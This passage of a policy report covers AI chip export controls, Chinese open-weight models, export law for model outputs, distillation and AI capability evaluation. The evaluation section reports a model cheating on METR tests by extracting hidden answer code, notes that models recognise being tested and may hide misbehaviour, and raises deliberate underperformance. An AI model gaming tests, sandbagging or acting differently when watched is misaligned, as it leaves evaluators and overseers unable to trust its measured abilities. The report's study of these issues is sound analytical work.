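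Cases like these show only what investigators have found. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated in 2025 that smugglers had brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. If the median is about right and the chips were all H100s, the chips smuggled that year had about 185 times the computing power of the new rental limit.

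BIS had few people to prevent this. The same study found that BIS had one export control officer for all of Southeast Asia and Australasia, and a total budget of about $190 million a year. An officer can visit a warehouse to see whether the servers are there, but cannot check who is logged in to them. The new rule deals with this shortage by making private companies do the checking. They have better access to this information than BIS does, but they want to make the sale, and a determined customer can hide behind several layers of companies.

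The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) now expects sellers to find out who controls a data centre's customers. For example, they must trace the parent of a company that rents chips in Osaka. A separate rule would extend restrictions on listed companies to their affiliates, but BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls* (2026) delayed it until January 2027. Until then, some affiliates of companies on US restricted lists can still buy other controlled goods.

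### Restraint or encouragement

The rental trade is evidence that the controls hurt Chinese companies. They probably would not have rented so many chips abroad, or paid smugglers, if they could have got enough good ones at home. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, said in 2024 that his company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not a lack of money.

Estimates of Chinese production support the same conclusion. Jeffrey Kessler of BIS told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make at most 200,000 AI chips that year. If each had about three-quarters of the computing power of an H100, they would equal some 150,000 H100s, close to the median estimate for smuggling in 2024. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a former US official who supports the controls, projected that the total computing power of Huawei's output would fall from about 5% of Nvidia's in 2025 to 2% in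 2027, because Nvidia was growing faster. Both forecasts come from people on one side of the debate, and Huawei planned to make considerably more chips in 2026 than Kessler's figure for 2025.

Critics argue that the controls help Huawei by giving it customers who would otherwise buy from Nvidia. Huang called the controls a failure in May 2025 and said that Nvidia's share of the Chinese market had fallen from 95% to 50% in four years. He had a commercial interest in saying so, but the argument is plausible because chip designers need large orders to pay for the next generation, and software developers write for the chips their customers own. Once Chinese programmers have moved their work to Huawei's software, American companies may not win them back even if the controls end.

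Defenders reply that China was spending heavily on its own chip industry before the controls began. In 2025 its regulators reportedly discouraged companies from buying some of the weaker chips that Nvidia was still allowed to sell there, so the Chinese government was itself creating demand for domestic products. Defenders add that Chinese factories are short of manufacturing equipment and advanced memory, which US and allied controls also restrict. More orders do not end those shortages quickly, but the revenue could fund years of work on ending them, so controls that succeed in the short run may produce a stronger competitor later.

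Restricting rentals limits Chinese companies' access to chips, but it can also reduce American leverage over them. A Chinese company that rents Nvidia chips in Malaysia keeps using American technology, and the United States can pressure the operator to cut it off in a crisis. If the company moves to Huawei chips at home, the United States loses that leverage. But cutting off a customer doesn't recover a model it has already trained, since the company can copy the weights to China. The leverage is therefore more useful against companies that rent chips to run their models every day than against those that need them for a few months of training, yet BIS set the same limit for both.

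## Open-weight models and model outputs

A Chinese company that trains a model on rented chips abroad can copy the weights back to China or publish them. In mid-2026 two Chinese developers published the strongest open-weight models yet, and people in almost any country could download them without a licence. Capability also spreads through closed models' answers. A single answer may contain information that export law restricts, or a rival may train its own model on millions of harmless answers.

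### Two Chinese releases

Researchers from Tsinghua University founded Z.ai in Beijing in 2019. The company released GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026, four days after the Commerce Department's letter to Anthropic. The National Law Review notes that Z.ai released the model under the MIT licence, which lets people use, change and sell software as long as they keep the copyright notice.

Moonshot AI, another Chinese company, launched Kimi K3 on its own platform on 16 July and promised to publish the weights by 27 July. Within days it stopped taking new subscribers because it lacked the computing capacity to serve them, according to Scientific American's *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race*. The weights appeared on 27 July on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. Willison (2026) reports in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3* that the model has 2.8 trillion parameters in a 1.56-terabyte file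 and that seven providers were already offering it. Hardly anyone can run a model that big at home, but a company can rent the machines to do it.

K3's licence is more restrictive than GLM-5.2's. The licence on Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3* page lets anyone copy, modify and sell the model, but a business that sells access to models needs a separate agreement with Moonshot if it and its affiliates take in more than $20 million over any 12 months. A bank that runs K3 on its own servers for its own staff pays nothing. Interconnected, a technology blog, calls the threshold "comically low" because almost every cloud platform exceeds it, and expects Moonshot to take a share of the platforms' revenue. Publishing the weights therefore let Moonshot, which is short of chips, reach customers through other companies' chips.

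Z.ai delayed releasing the weights of its next model, GLM-5.3, because of the cybersecurity risk, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, though they were out by mid-October. No export rule had stopped the release of its previous model, so the company apparently chose to wait on its own.

### The law on published weights

American export law barely restricts either model. Chinese companies made both outside the United States. BIS had a rule on foreign models trained with American chips, but it covered only closed weights, and BIS removed it in November 2026. An American who passes on a copy can rely on the exclusion for published software and technology. That exclusion requires that people can share the material further without restriction, which raises a small doubt about K3 because Moonshot's licence restricts certain commercial uses. But the licence leaves people free to pass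 the weights on, so K3 probably qualifies.

The exclusion doesn't cover private versions. If a company in Boston trained GLM-5.2 further on its own unpublished radar designs and kept the new weights private, it might need a licence to send those weights abroad.

BIS could amend the rule to keep powerful weights under control after publication, as it once did with encryption source code. An American developer would then need permission to publish such weights, and would probably challenge the requirement as a restriction on speech. The Chinese developer Z.ai could still publish its weights without permission.

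Washington could instead try to stop Americans from using Chinese models. Courts might treat a simple download as an exempt transfer of information, according to Peter Harrell, a former Biden administration official cited in Interconnected. Companies that host K3 have a weaker claim to that exemption because Moonshot's new licence requires them to have a contract with Moonshot. The Commerce Department has a little-used power to block technology transactions with "foreign adversary" companies, and a contract is clearly a transaction. The government could also put Moonshot on a sanctions list. Either measure would affect American hosts much more than someone who has already downloaded the model.

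China has its own list of technologies whose export is banned or requires a licence. In 2020 it added several AI functions, including speech recognition, software for understanding what a user says to a machine, and the kind of recommendation system that TikTok uses. These entries describe particular functions and do not mention model weights. Officials could perhaps stretch the entry on understanding users to cover a chatbot and block its release, but Beijing let both companies publish. It may see more advantage in foreign programmers building on Chinese models than in keeping the models at home.

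Neither the Wassenaar lists nor the common list in EU Regulation 2021/821, which follows them, has an entry for general-purpose AI models. According to SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, a model might still fall under an existing entry as software "specially designed or modified" to develop, produce or use a listed item, or as technology "required" for the item to reach its controlled performance. A model that a missile manufacturer trained on its own test data to steer a particular missile could meet either description, but a general-purpose model almost certainly meets neither.

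Both regimes also generally exempt software and technology in the public domain, and copyright conditions such as Moonshot's do not remove the exemption. Some catch-all controls cover unlisted items meant for nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, or for military use in countries under an arms embargo. These controls depend on the exporter having a particular recipient in mind, which someone who posts weights online does not have.

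SIPRI suggests that governments publish guidance on how they interpret "required" and "specially designed", and add control-list entries for sensitive applications such as facial recognition. These changes would help a company selling a specialised model to a foreign police force, but would not help much with general-purpose models. SIPRI accepts that controlling every widely applicable model would seriously disrupt trade and AI development.

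### How far behind the open models are

If open-weight models were years behind, none of this would matter much to a government trying to control the frontier. CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, measured the gap by a method from educational testing called item response theory. In its evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese open-weight model, CAISI (2026) treated models as students and tasks as exam questions. It gave each model an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and assumed that

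probability of success = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

CAISI used the results of 35 models on 16 benchmarks to estimate the models' abilities and the tasks' difficulty on a shared scale. A model succeeds half the time on a task whose difficulty equals its ability, and an extra 200 points of ability roughly triples the odds of success. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, so GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93% of the time on a task that DeepSeek's model solves half the time.

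CAISI expressed the gap in months by matching DeepSeek V4 Pro to an American model at its level, GPT-5, which was released about eight months earlier. The benchmarks in DeepSeek's own report implied a gap of only two months. CAISI's figure is more believable because a developer can tune a model for public tests or leave out unflattering results, whereas CAISI committed to its benchmarks in advance and included some that are not public. On one of the non-public benchmarks, in which a model must rewrite a program in another language, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%.

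In July, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found GLM-5.2 similar overall to GPT-5.2, which was six months older, and similar in cyber capabilities to Anthropic's Opus 4.6, which was four months older. GLM-5.2 scored 91% on a set of graduate-level science questions, close to the 93% scored by Anthropic's Mythos Preview, but 42% on the program-rewriting test, where Mythos Preview scored 80%.

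Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines many benchmarks into one index. In May 2026 it reported that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. An earlier edition of the comparison had put the lag at three months. Epoch also found that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from four months to 14. The four-month and seven-month averages cover different periods and different groups of models, so they don't show that the gap narrowed.

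For export controls, the more relevant comparison is what the models can do in a cyberattack. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) gave models 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program or breaking a cipher, with five attempts at each. It also put them in a simulated company network called "The Last Ones", where an attacker must complete 32 steps that would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reported in July that GLM-5.2 matched a closed model four months older on the short tasks and one almost seven months older in the simulated network. For open models released between January and September 2025, the gap had been six to ten months.

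*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that Kimi K3 reached step 17 of the simulated attack on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the most capable American models. It finished the whole attack in one of ten attempts. The testers concluded that K3 could attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself, once someone had given it a way in. They also asked it to build working attacks from 41 known flaws in the software that runs web pages in Google's Chrome browser, but it never managed to run code of its choice on the target. The strongest American models did so for 20 of the flaws on average.

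Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reported that the gap on cyber tasks was six to seven months by October, with GLM-5.3 the best open model. In late November, Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* estimated that the general gap could grow to nine months because of tighter rules on renting chips and better defences against copying. This is a forecast, since the rental rule was then only about a week old.

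All these figures measure how long ago closed models had the abilities that open models have now, so they may be a poor guide to how soon open models will match today's best closed models. In April 2026, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 produced some of the largest jumps in cyber capability that AISI had seen. AISI warned that its estimate could not predict whether open models would repeat them.

### What a few months buy

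Even if a control keeps every foreigner from using a closed model, foreigners can download a comparable open-weight model within a year if such models stay four to eight months behind closed ones. They can also remove its safeguards, though they may not need to. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious questions about hacking but never refused when asked to carry out the steps of building an attack.

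The open models are also cheaper to run. At list prices, one long attempt at AISI's simulated attack cost about $85 with Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. An attacker could make about 70 attempts with DeepSeek V4 Pro for the price of one with Opus 4.6, although a weaker model may get stuck at the same step every time.

This is strong evidence for Cremean's view that American agencies had imposed few controls on AI software by 2025 because such controls would not work. It is weaker evidence against controls that aim only at delay. AISI argues that the gap gives defenders time to prepare, as long as they have the best closed models. A software company could use such a model to find a flaw in its own code and release a fix before any open model can find the same flaw.

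That argument is persuasive for a company that can fix its product in a week and update every customer automatically. It is weaker for a hospital with old equipment that nobody updates, and it barely applies to biological weapons, because a software update can't protect people from a disease. Countries can use the time to stockpile vaccines or improve screening of DNA orders, but both usually take longer than eight months.

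The delay is also wasted if the control keeps defenders from using the model. The June order denied security teams access to Mythos 5 for two weeks of a period that may last only four months. A control meant to give defenders time would let them use the model first, including those in allied countries. Some defenders also need open weights. The Decoder reports that Hugging Face relied on open-weight models to fend off an attack on its systems in 2026.

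Officials have not decided how long a lead they want. Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, writes that people in Washington told her stricter export controls would put the US far enough ahead to slow down safely. When she asked how far that was, nobody had a clear answer. Without a target, it's hard to say whether a control that adds two months to the lead has succeeded.

### When an answer is an export

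A closed model may still reveal controlled information in its answers. Suppose an engineer in São Paulo asks an American model how to cool the turbine blades of a jet engine, a subject under strict US controls. If the answer includes the working details, she has received information that an American manufacturer would have needed a licence to email her.

Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies* argues that existing law can cover a model's answers. The Export Administration Regulations (EAR) define technology by what the information is needed for. The International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), which the State Department uses to control weapons exports, define "technical data" in much the same way. Neither definition depends on whether a person or a machine wrote the text.

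The article describes tests in which the Law Reform Institute asked models from four leading American developers about several categories of weapons on the US Munitions List. An expert who used to classify such items for the State Department helped judge the replies. In response to plain questions, without any jailbreak, every model produced information that would probably count as controlled in at least one category. But nobody built anything to test whether the information was correct, and outsiders cannot check the result because the institute did not name the categories. People who took part in the tests wrote the article, and they want the government to act on the results.

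Export controls exempt public information, and models learn largely from public text, so many of their answers will be exempt too. Just Security gives three reasons why some will not be. A model can combine scattered facts into a design that nobody has published. Under the ITAR, information counts as public only if it is released through certain channels, such as bookshops, libraries and some university research. A private reply to one user does not make the information public. The first reason is probably the most important and the hardest to apply, since somebody would have to search the published literature to learn whether the design was new.

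The next problem is deciding who exported the information. The engineer in São Paulo can't be the exporter, because she received it. Under the EAR, the exporter is the person in the United States with the authority to "determine and control" the sending. According to Just Security, this best describes the company that built the model and let her use it. In 2009 BIS advised that a company renting out computers is not the exporter of its customers' results, but those customers brought the program and the data, whereas here the company's model supplies the knowledge. Civil penalties for export violations do not require intent, so a developer could be liable even if the user tricked the model.

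An AI developer would struggle to comply with export controls on model outputs. A company that emails a turbine drawing knows what the drawing shows and who will open it, and can spend a day on the paperwork. An AI company would have to do the same work for each reply, within seconds, for a user it knows only by an account name. It would also need to know the user's nationality and location, and users can lie about both. Just Security points out that sending the same information may need no licence for a Canadian in Canada, may need one for a South African in the United States, and may be forbidden for a Russian in Russia.

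If a developer's model refused every question near a controlled subject, it would turn away students and ordinary engineers, because the export control lists cover so much of aerospace, electronics and manufacturing. Those users could take their questions to a Chinese model instead. Just Security recommends that the government set strict expectations for the most sensitive subjects and looser ones elsewhere, and take account of what people can already learn from foreign models. This is sensible because no filter will catch everything, so every developer would violate a rule that required perfection.

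The problem is easier to manage inside the laboratories. Foreign employees may use unreleased models with fewer safeguards, and an answer that gives one of these employees controlled information could be a deemed export. Universities and defence contractors already handle similar risks with technology control plans, which set out who may see what and require access logs and staff training. An AI company knows its employees' nationalities, so it can do the same.

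When a user runs an open-weight model locally, no one exports its output. If an engineer runs GLM-5.2 on a server in São Paulo, the model's answers never leave Brazil. A strict American rule on outputs would therefore miss this unmonitored use while applying to companies that can monitor their users.

### Distillation

Distillation transfers a model's general ability without transferring its weights, even if no single answer contains anything controlled. A developer trains its own model (the student) to predict the replies of a stronger one (the teacher) one token at a time, adjusting the student's weights whenever it gives the teacher's next token a low probability. Replies that show the teacher's reasoning are especially useful because the student learns the steps as well as the result.

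In distillation, a student model can learn a lot from relatively few examples of another model's output. In 2025 DeepSeek reported that it had used about 800,000 examples from its own R1 model to teach several smaller models to reason. This was open and lawful, and developers often use distillation to make cheap versions of their own products. American companies object when others distill their models without permission.

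In February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and a third Chinese company, MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. It attributed over 13 million of them to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. OpenAI made a similar complaint about DeepSeek to a congressional committee the same month.

If Anthropic's numbers are right, Moonshot collected about four times as many examples as DeepSeek used for its smaller models, which is enough to affect a model's performance. DeepSeek collected less than a fifth as many as it used for those models, which could hardly explain the quality of its models. Even 3.4 million replies of 1,000 tokens each are a tiny fraction of the trillions of tokens used in a large model's initial training. Distillation might improve a model's coding or reasoning, but it does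 not replace the chips and data needed to build the model.

The evidence of distillation comes from the accusers, who can see the accounts but not what the Chinese companies did with the replies. Several Chinese laboratories deny that distillation explains their progress, according to Tom's Hardware. DeepSeek has said that it did not deliberately train R1 on OpenAI's answers, although its web data probably contained some that other people had posted. Commentators often treat distillation as established. Zvi, for example, mentions in passing in *GLM-5.2 Is The New Best Open Model* that the model is distilled from Claude.

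The Decoder suggested that distillation might explain why K3 did so badly at building attacks. This is plausible, because a student model can't learn how to answer dangerous requests from a teacher model that refuses them. But K3 could also have done badly because Moonshot had less computing power or did not train it for that work.

American developers have several weak legal remedies against competitors that train on their models' outputs. Their terms of service forbid it, so they can sue for breach of contract, but collecting damages from a company in Beijing would be difficult. A copyright claim is doubtful because American law requires a human author. Trade secret law normally allows reverse engineering, though a company that lied to open thousands of accounts may have obtained the outputs by improper means. The lies might also support a charge of fraud.

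Export licensing fits worst because it examines items one at a time. A model's reply explaining a spreadsheet formula isn't controlled technology, and collecting three million other replies doesn't change that. BIS could add the companies that collected the replies to its Entity List. That would punish the companies, but it would not recover the replies or any weights they had already published.

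Developers can do more to protect themselves by closing suspicious accounts, limiting how much one customer may ask, and hiding the model's reasoning. Anthropic described stronger defences in October, and Tom's Hardware cites a report that DeepSeek is having difficulty with such measures.

The case for controlling closed models depends partly on how well these defences work. If Chinese developers would have made the same progress without answers from American models, restricting foreign access to a closed model gains only the four to eight months. If they depend on those answers, tighter access would also slow later open models and widen the gap. Chinese releases over the next year should give some indication of which is true, though the effect of these defences will be hard to separate from that of the November chip rule, which began within weeks of them.

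## Computer science: measuring what a model can do

CAISI and AISI needed tests to estimate how far open-weight models trail closed ones, and a government would need tests to enforce any rule that covers only models above a certain level of ability. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a non-profit in Berkeley, California, is one of the best-known testers. It measures models by the length of the tasks they can complete, where a task's length is the time a skilled person needs for it. In June 2026 METR failed to get a usable number for a leading model, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, because the result was 11.3 hours, about 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how it scored the attempts in which the model had cheated (METR, 2026).

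If a government had required an export licence for any model that reached 40 hours, Sol would have been exempt on the first figure and covered on the other two. METR considered none of the three figures robust. Yet Buntz reported in *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Sol sets a coding record* (2026) that Sol had just set a record of 88.8 on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of practical command-line work.

### How a time horizon works

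METR introduced its measure, the time horizon, in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). The tasks come mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a program can check each result. METR pays professionals with an average of about five years' experience to attempt the tasks as fast as they can. It takes the geometric mean of the successful times, which reduces the effect of any very slow attempt.

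The model attempts the same tasks through a harness, the software that gives it tools and passes it the result of each step. METR runs each task six times, as it explains in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. It then fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped line that predicts the chance of success from the logarithm of the human time. Because of the logarithm, going from one hour to two counts as much as going from ten hours to twenty. CAISI used the same kind of curve to compare DeepSeek V4 Pro with American models, but it inferred a task's difficulty from how well models did on it, while METR uses human working time. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve gives the model an even chance:

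probability of success = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^k)

Here t is the time a person needs, h is the 50% time horizon, and k sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer.

METR's original figures for Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model from late 2025, show how this works. Its 50% horizon was 289 minutes and its 80% horizon was 27 minutes. An 80% chance means odds of four to one, so (289 / 27)^k must equal 4, which makes k about 0.585. For an eight-hour task, t is 480 minutes:

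(480 / 289)^0.585 ≈ 1.35, so the probability is 1 / 2.35, or about 43%

Opus 4.5 therefore had a fair chance of completing a full day's work but would have failed one in five tasks of about half an hour. Each doubling of task length cuts the odds of success by only about a third. If the same curve held for very short tasks, the model would have been 99% reliable only on tasks of about seven seconds. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon, partly because a few broken tasks could make the estimate useless.

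Anthropic has since replaced Opus 4.5 with several stronger models, so the example illustrates the arithmetic, not the current state of AI. The estimate was imprecise even at the time. METR's 95% interval for the 50% horizon ran from 110 to 1,268 minutes. With the same k, that range puts the chance of success on an eight-hour task anywhere between 30% and 64%.

A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take a person about two hours. Models usually finish such tasks several times faster, if they finish them at all. The 50% success rate at that length is an average across tasks, and the chance of success on a particular task can be much higher or lower. METR found that GPT-5, whose horizon was a little over two hours, always succeeded on about a third of the tasks near that length, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. This variation matters to anyone who can retry.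 If each attempt at the eight-hour task had an independent 43% chance of success, three attempts would give an 81% chance of at least one success, but retrying is useless on a task that the model never solves.

### Why the number moves

METR (2026) reports that the suite it used for Sol has 228 tasks, only 31 of which would take a person eight hours or more. The Decoder notes in *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests* that only five would take 16 hours or more. Once a model solves most of the long tasks, few remain to show where its ability ends. If Opus 4.5 had succeeded on 60% of eight-hour tasks instead of 43%, with the same k, its horizon would have been 16 hours instead of just under five. With 31 long tasks, that higher success rate would mean solving about five more. METR's estimate for the next model, Opus 4.6, was 12 hours, with an interval from 5 to 66.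 Lee (2026), in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, quotes a METR researcher who called the measurement "extremely noisy".

Cheating undermined the Sol result so much because it affected these few long tasks. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods that the task forbids. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. METR normally counts such attempts as failures, which gave an estimate of 11.3 hours with an interval from 5 to 40 hours. Discarding them left no data for several of the most informative tasks, so the resulting estimate of 71 hours had an interval from 13 to 11,400 hours. The upper end is more than five years of full-time work. Counting them as successes gave the figure of more than 270 hours.

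METR's usual practice makes sense if the question is whether a model can do the work, because a stolen answer doesn't show whether it can. An official worried about hacking might see it differently, because a model that gets into files it was not supposed to read has shown a relevant skill, though this is no evidence that it can do a week of ordinary programming.

A model may also recognise that it is being tested. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham and colleagues (2025) gave models records of conversations and tasks, some from tests and some from ordinary use, and asked which were which. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83 and people scored 0.92. Newer models are probably better at this. METR saw Sol reason about the evaluation environment, and pointed out that if the next model misbehaves much less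 in tests, it may have improved or it may have learned to avoid detection. An ordinary pre-release test can't show which of these happened.

Some test questions are wrong. In February 2026 OpenAI audited SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real programming problems that developers had used for years to advertise their models. Of the 138 problems that models often failed, it found that at least 59.4% (about 82 problems, or 16% of the benchmark) had flawed checks that rejected correct solutions. OpenAI also found that leading models had been trained on some of the problems, which pushes scores up. Because these errors work in opposite directions, nobody can correct an old score by adding or subtracting a fixed amount. METR's suite has had similar faults on a smaller scale. When METR revised it in January 2026, it added 73 tasks, removed 15 and changed 53, generally because the instructions for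 the removed or changed tasks were confusing, the tasks were easy to cheat on, or the scoring was faulty. GPT-5's horizon rose from 138 to 214 minutes, though the model had not changed.

Results also depend on the harness. Suppose a model solves 60% of a set of puzzles with a tester's standard harness and 90% with one its developer tuned to help it track earlier moves. The lower score is better for comparing developers, because the standard harness gives every model the same tools. A rule about danger should probably use the higher score, since an attacker will use whatever tools work best. When METR changed its testing software, the effects were modest. On identical tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.5's score went from 122 minutes to 164 and that of OpenAI's o3 from 94 to 78, both well within the margins of error.

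The human times are also uncertain, because METR had timed people on only five of its 31 long tasks and estimated the rest. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, objects that METR timed a very small and biased sample of people, and concludes that the measure is almost no evidence of whether AI will replace workers or endanger anyone. METR agrees that its times are probably too long, because its contractors lack the background an employee would have for each task.

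I think Witkin goes too far, because a consistent error in the human times changes the chart's level but not its slope. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays a report that METR's latest figures double about every 3.6 months, or grow roughly tenfold a year. If the human times were all ten times too long, models would reach a given horizon about a year later than the chart implies. An error of that size would be serious for a legal threshold but fairly small for someone deciding whether to prepare.

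### From a test score to harm

People often confuse three claims: that a model can do something in a test, that it will do it in ordinary use, and that harm will follow.

Computer science can establish the test result, subject to the errors above, but success is stronger evidence about a model's ability than failure. A model that breaks into a test network has the ability to do so, while a failure shows only that it failed with the testers' tools in the time they had. METR had access to Claude Opus 5.5 for ten business days and tried it on five tasks. METR (2026) stated that this work was not meant to verify compliance with any specific threshold in Anthropic's policies, so a regulator who treated such a report as clearance would be assuming more than METR claimed.

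Performance in use is harder to predict. OpenAI and Google have published figures on how often their models succeed at tasks that come up inside the companies. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses these figures to calculate that the models are 80% reliable on tasks that take a person about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, after an adjustment for unclear requests and faulty tools. METR's tests had found Claude Mythos Preview 80% reliable on tasks of around four hours. The figures aren't directly comparable, because a researcher who knows her own project can do in minutes what would take a METR contractor hours. But Naam also finds that OpenAI's internal figure grew much more slowly from June to October than the tests would predict, and a constant error in the human times can't explain that.

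Part of the reason is that METR's tasks have clear instructions and a checkable answer, while an employer also cares whether colleagues can read and maintain the code. In 2025 METR gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet 18 tasks from real open-source projects. The code passed the automatic checks in 38% of cases, but none of it was fit to merge without further work. Bengio, Clare and Prunkl add in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* that developers sometimes tune models for benchmarks in ways that do not carry over to real use.

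Test results probably predict a model's real-world performance better for hacking than for office work. An attacker usually finds out at once whether an attack has worked, does not need readable code, and can move on to another target after a failure. So the gap that Naam describes is little reassurance to a hospital worried about being hacked, although it may reassure an accountant worried about being replaced by AI.

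The harm a model does depends on many things that no test of the model can measure. To estimate the damage that Kimi K3 might do, for example, an official would need to know how many weakly defended networks exist, how many criminals would bother to attack them, what those criminals could already do with older tools, and how quickly the networks' owners would notice an attack. Computer scientists can help with the last question, but the others are for economists, criminologists and intelligence agencies. The dispute over the severity of the Fable 5 jailbreak was largely about the comparison with older tools.

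### What a safety case adds

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use, with evidence for each step. Britain has required one for every offshore oil platform since the early 1990s, after the Piper Alpha disaster killed 167 people. Clymer and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases*, adapted the idea to AI. A developer might argue that its model is unable to cause a catastrophe, that safeguards would stop it, or that it would behave well even without them. (They also consider relying on the judgement of other, trustworthy AI systems.)

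A developer might claim that its model can't help an amateur break into a hospital's network, and could support the claim with failed attempts on a simulated network. The argument works only if that network was no harder to break into than a real hospital's, the testers used tools as good as an attacker's, the model did not deliberately underperform, and a hundred more attempts would not have changed the result. A table of scores omits these premises. Once the developer has written them down, a critic can challenge the weakest one, and an official can see which changes, such as a better harness, would reopen the question.

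METR's conclusion about Sol shows why this would help. METR had no reliable time horizon for the model, but judged from other test scores that OpenAI had shared and the long-term trend in AI capabilities that it would not enable fully automated AI research. This was a sensible judgement, but it depended on the developer's own numbers and on the assumption that Sol was not a sudden leap, both of which would have to be justified in a safety case.

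These arguments will get harder to make as models become more capable, because developers can no longer argue that a model is unable to do harm and must instead argue about how it will behave. METR (2025) planned to begin work on such "alignment safety cases" in 2026. These cases depend heavily on evidence about a model's conduct, the evidence that is least reliable when a model recognises that it is being tested.

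The written argument in a safety case can also be a bad one. In 2006 a British military Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. The official review found that the people who prepared the aircraft's safety case had assumed from the start that it was safe and had treated the work as paperwork. An AI developer that writes the safety case for its own product has a similar temptation, so somebody outside the company has to be able to reject the safety case. Safety cases also cannot settle how much risk is acceptable, which is a political decision.

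### Whether measurement can keep up

On an optimistic view of these failures, evaluation is a young engineering science whose practitioners are finding and fixing their mistakes. METR published all three results for Sol, rather than only the 11.3-hour figure, and explained why it trusted none of them.

The tools have improved as well. METR has replaced its own testing software with Inspect, an open-source system from AISI, so the two organisations can reproduce each other's work more easily. METR's *Featured Research* includes a collection of examples of cheating and deliberate underperformance, which other testers can use to check their detection methods. In mid-2026, AISI tested GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 on a simulated company network, where models earn credit for each step they complete. Partial scores let testers learn something even from models that never finish, and get more information from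 a small number of long tasks.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) describes a new set of tests that METR released in November. The set includes much longer tasks and some that require judgement. According to the report that Faisal relays, models such as GPT-6 Astra reached about a working week on the longer tasks. The results on judgement were much weaker. METR asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff found none of the evaluations clearly useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who has often criticised AI benchmarks, welcomed the broader tests but said that much more work was needed.

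Testers are also getting more access to the systems. Four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic studying whether AI was speeding up its research. They had access to staff interviews, results from unreleased models, and figures on how the company trains its models and how much computing power it uses. Six METR employees are to have access much like that of Anthropic's own staff, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). But before the report came out, Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most useful, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), so outsiders have to take METR's word for much of it.

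METR also depends on the companies' goodwill. According to The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?*, it receives free computing credits, but no money, from the major developers. OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about Sol's risks that drew on confidential information. METR says that OpenAI's review did not change its conclusions, but warns the public not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight. Better tests won't end this dependence, but a government could by giving testers a legal right to see the systems and publish what they find.

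The harder problem for the optimists is how fast models are improving. METR more than doubled its supply of long tasks in January 2026, but a METR (2026) progress report the next month described the new suite as nearly saturated, meaning that the best models could already do most of it. If the length of the tasks models can complete grows tenfold a year, a suite that can test them on week-long tasks now would need tasks of ten working weeks by late 2027. Having three experts attempt one such task would take 1,200 hours of paid work. METR will probably have to estimate how long more of its tasks take people, instead of timing them, or find a different measure of difficulty. Either choice would make the results harder to compare with earlier ones.

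Running an existing suite of tasks takes METR at least one or two weeks, which fits within the 30 days that the June executive order allows for government testing before release. Designing and timing new tasks takes far longer, so testers have to start that work before the models exist.

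## Economics: will AI speed up growth and its own development?

Testers can measure existing models, but officials also need to know how much better the next ones will be and how soon they will arrive. If AI systems speed up the research that produces their successors, a 30-day review before release will take up a larger share of each model's useful life, and any fixed threshold will go out of date sooner. Whether this speedup can sustain itself is partly an economic question, because it depends on how much each extra unit of input adds to output and which inputs run short.

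People usually call the process recursive self-improvement, but they mean different things by it. METR (2026) notes that some writers use the term for any feedback from capable models to better ones, and others only for fully autonomous research. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) ask the narrower question of whether AI progress would keep getting faster even if a company stopped adding staff and chips. They call this self-sustaining acceleration.

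### A small gain or an explosion

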